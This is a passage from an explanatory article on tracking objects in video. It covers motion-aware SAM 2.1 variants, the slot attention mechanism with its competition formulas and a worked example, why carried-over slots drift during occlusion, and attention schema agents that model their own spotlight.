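Using motion also helps. SAMURAI, another extension of SAM 2.1, uses motion to help choose masks and memories. On the same videos, it scored 0.680 for quality and 0.930 for robustness, nearly as high as the tracker with anchor frames. A tracker can apparently avoid many of these confusions by describing its target better or by following the target's path more closely, but only following the path could work for identical cups.

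### Slots that compete for the image

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a network meant to divide a picture into objects without starting from a detection, as a track query does, or a click, as SAM 2 does. The network has several vectors called slots, which start with random values. In three rounds, the slots gather information from the picture, and ideally each ends up with one object.

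The method depends on a change to the attention layer. Normally, each query's weights add up to one across the inputs, and the queries don't compete with each other. In slot attention, the weights for each input add up to one across the slots. If M_ij is the score of slot j for input i, then

a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

so a slot can gain a larger share of an input only if the others lose some of theirs. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the inputs, with weights

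W_ij = a_ij / Σ_l a_lj

A small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.

Suppose two slots both prefer disc A, but slot 1 prefers it more. The table gives each slot's scores for the two discs and the weights it would use to read from them.

| Slot | Scores for A and B | Weights in an ordinary attention layer | Weights in slot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 4 and 2 | 88% and 12% | 59% and 41% |
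| Slot 2 | 3 and 2 | 73% and 27% | 35% and 65% |

In an ordinary layer, both slots read mainly from A. Competition shifts slot 2's reading towards B, and further rounds can sharpen the division. On pictures of up to six simple solid objects, the network's grouping of the pixels scored 98.8, where 100 is perfect agreement with the true objects. A version with an ordinary feed-forward network in place of slot attention scored 60.4.

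No slot has a fixed role. Locatello and colleagues prove that swapping the slots' starting values swaps their results, so which slot gets which object depends on the random start. They aptly compare slots to object files. In one of their tasks, the network has to redraw the picture from its slots, so each slot has to be a description of its object that includes colour, shape and position.

Their experiments used only still images. To follow objects through a video, a network can start each frame with the slots from the previous frame, so that slot 1 already resembles disc A and is likely to represent it again. If the slots started with new random values in every frame, nothing would keep A in the same slot.

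Carrying the slots over in this way has a weakness when an object is hidden. Suppose A goes behind a screen. Its slot loses nearly every competition and gets only 2 per cent of disc B and 4 per cent of the screen. The second formula divides these shares by their total, 6 per cent, so the slot receives a full-strength average of one third B and two thirds screen. The recurrent network that updates the slot can learn to keep some of the old content, but it receives only this average, which doesn't directly show how small the shares were.

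After a few frames, slot 1 may describe the screen better than it describes disc A. When A comes out from behind the screen, the slot that then fits it best will represent it. That could be a spare slot, or disc B's slot if the two discs look the same, in which case A would have changed slots even though nothing else about it had changed.

One remedy is to split each slot into parts with separate update rules. While an object is hidden, the part for appearance could stay unchanged and the part for position could continue along the object's path. The appearance part would help the network recover a disc of an unusual colour after a long time behind the screen. To tell two red discs apart, the network would have to rely on their predicted positions, which become less reliable the longer the discs stay hidden.

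Neither part would be an index like the b in the formula for a key. A slot's random starting values resemble one because they are arbitrary and differ between slots, but the updates gradually replace them with content. A designer could keep them in a part of the slot that never changes, but that part, like the note that reads "target 1", wouldn't be enough on its own to find the object in the next frame.

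### Models of where attention is directed

Some artificial agents have a state that represents their own attention instead of an object. According to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain controls visual attention using a simplified model of it, the attention schema. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether such a model would help an agent track and catch a ball in a noisy display. The agent saw the display clearly inside a spotlight that it could move. Its attention schema was an additional input that showed where the spotlight was.

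With the schema, the agent learned to keep the spotlight on the ball and to catch it. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched the schema off after training. An agent trained without a schema did poorly from the start, although its other input in principle contained enough information for the task.

Wilterson and Graziano built the schema into the agent, so their experiment didn't show whether a network would develop one. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention* by giving a similar agent additional resources that it could use in any way. When the agent was less certain where its spotlight was, these resources helped more and came to represent the spotlight's location, since an agent that can easily see where its spotlight is has little need for a separate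 model of it.

An attention schema describes the spotlight, not the ball. If two identical balls pass each other and the spotlight slips from one to the other, the schema still gives the spotlight's location correctly, but nothing in it would reveal that the agent is now following the wrong ball.

The schema could still support a pointer. To move the spotlight along with a ball, the agent needs information about where the spotlight is and where the ball is going. If the agent moves the spotlight by following the ball's motion, the spotlight works as a pointer, like an updated location code, and the agent can read the ball's current properties in the clear part of the display. The schema makes the spotlight easier to steer, but which ball the spotlight stays with depends on how the agent uses the input from that area.
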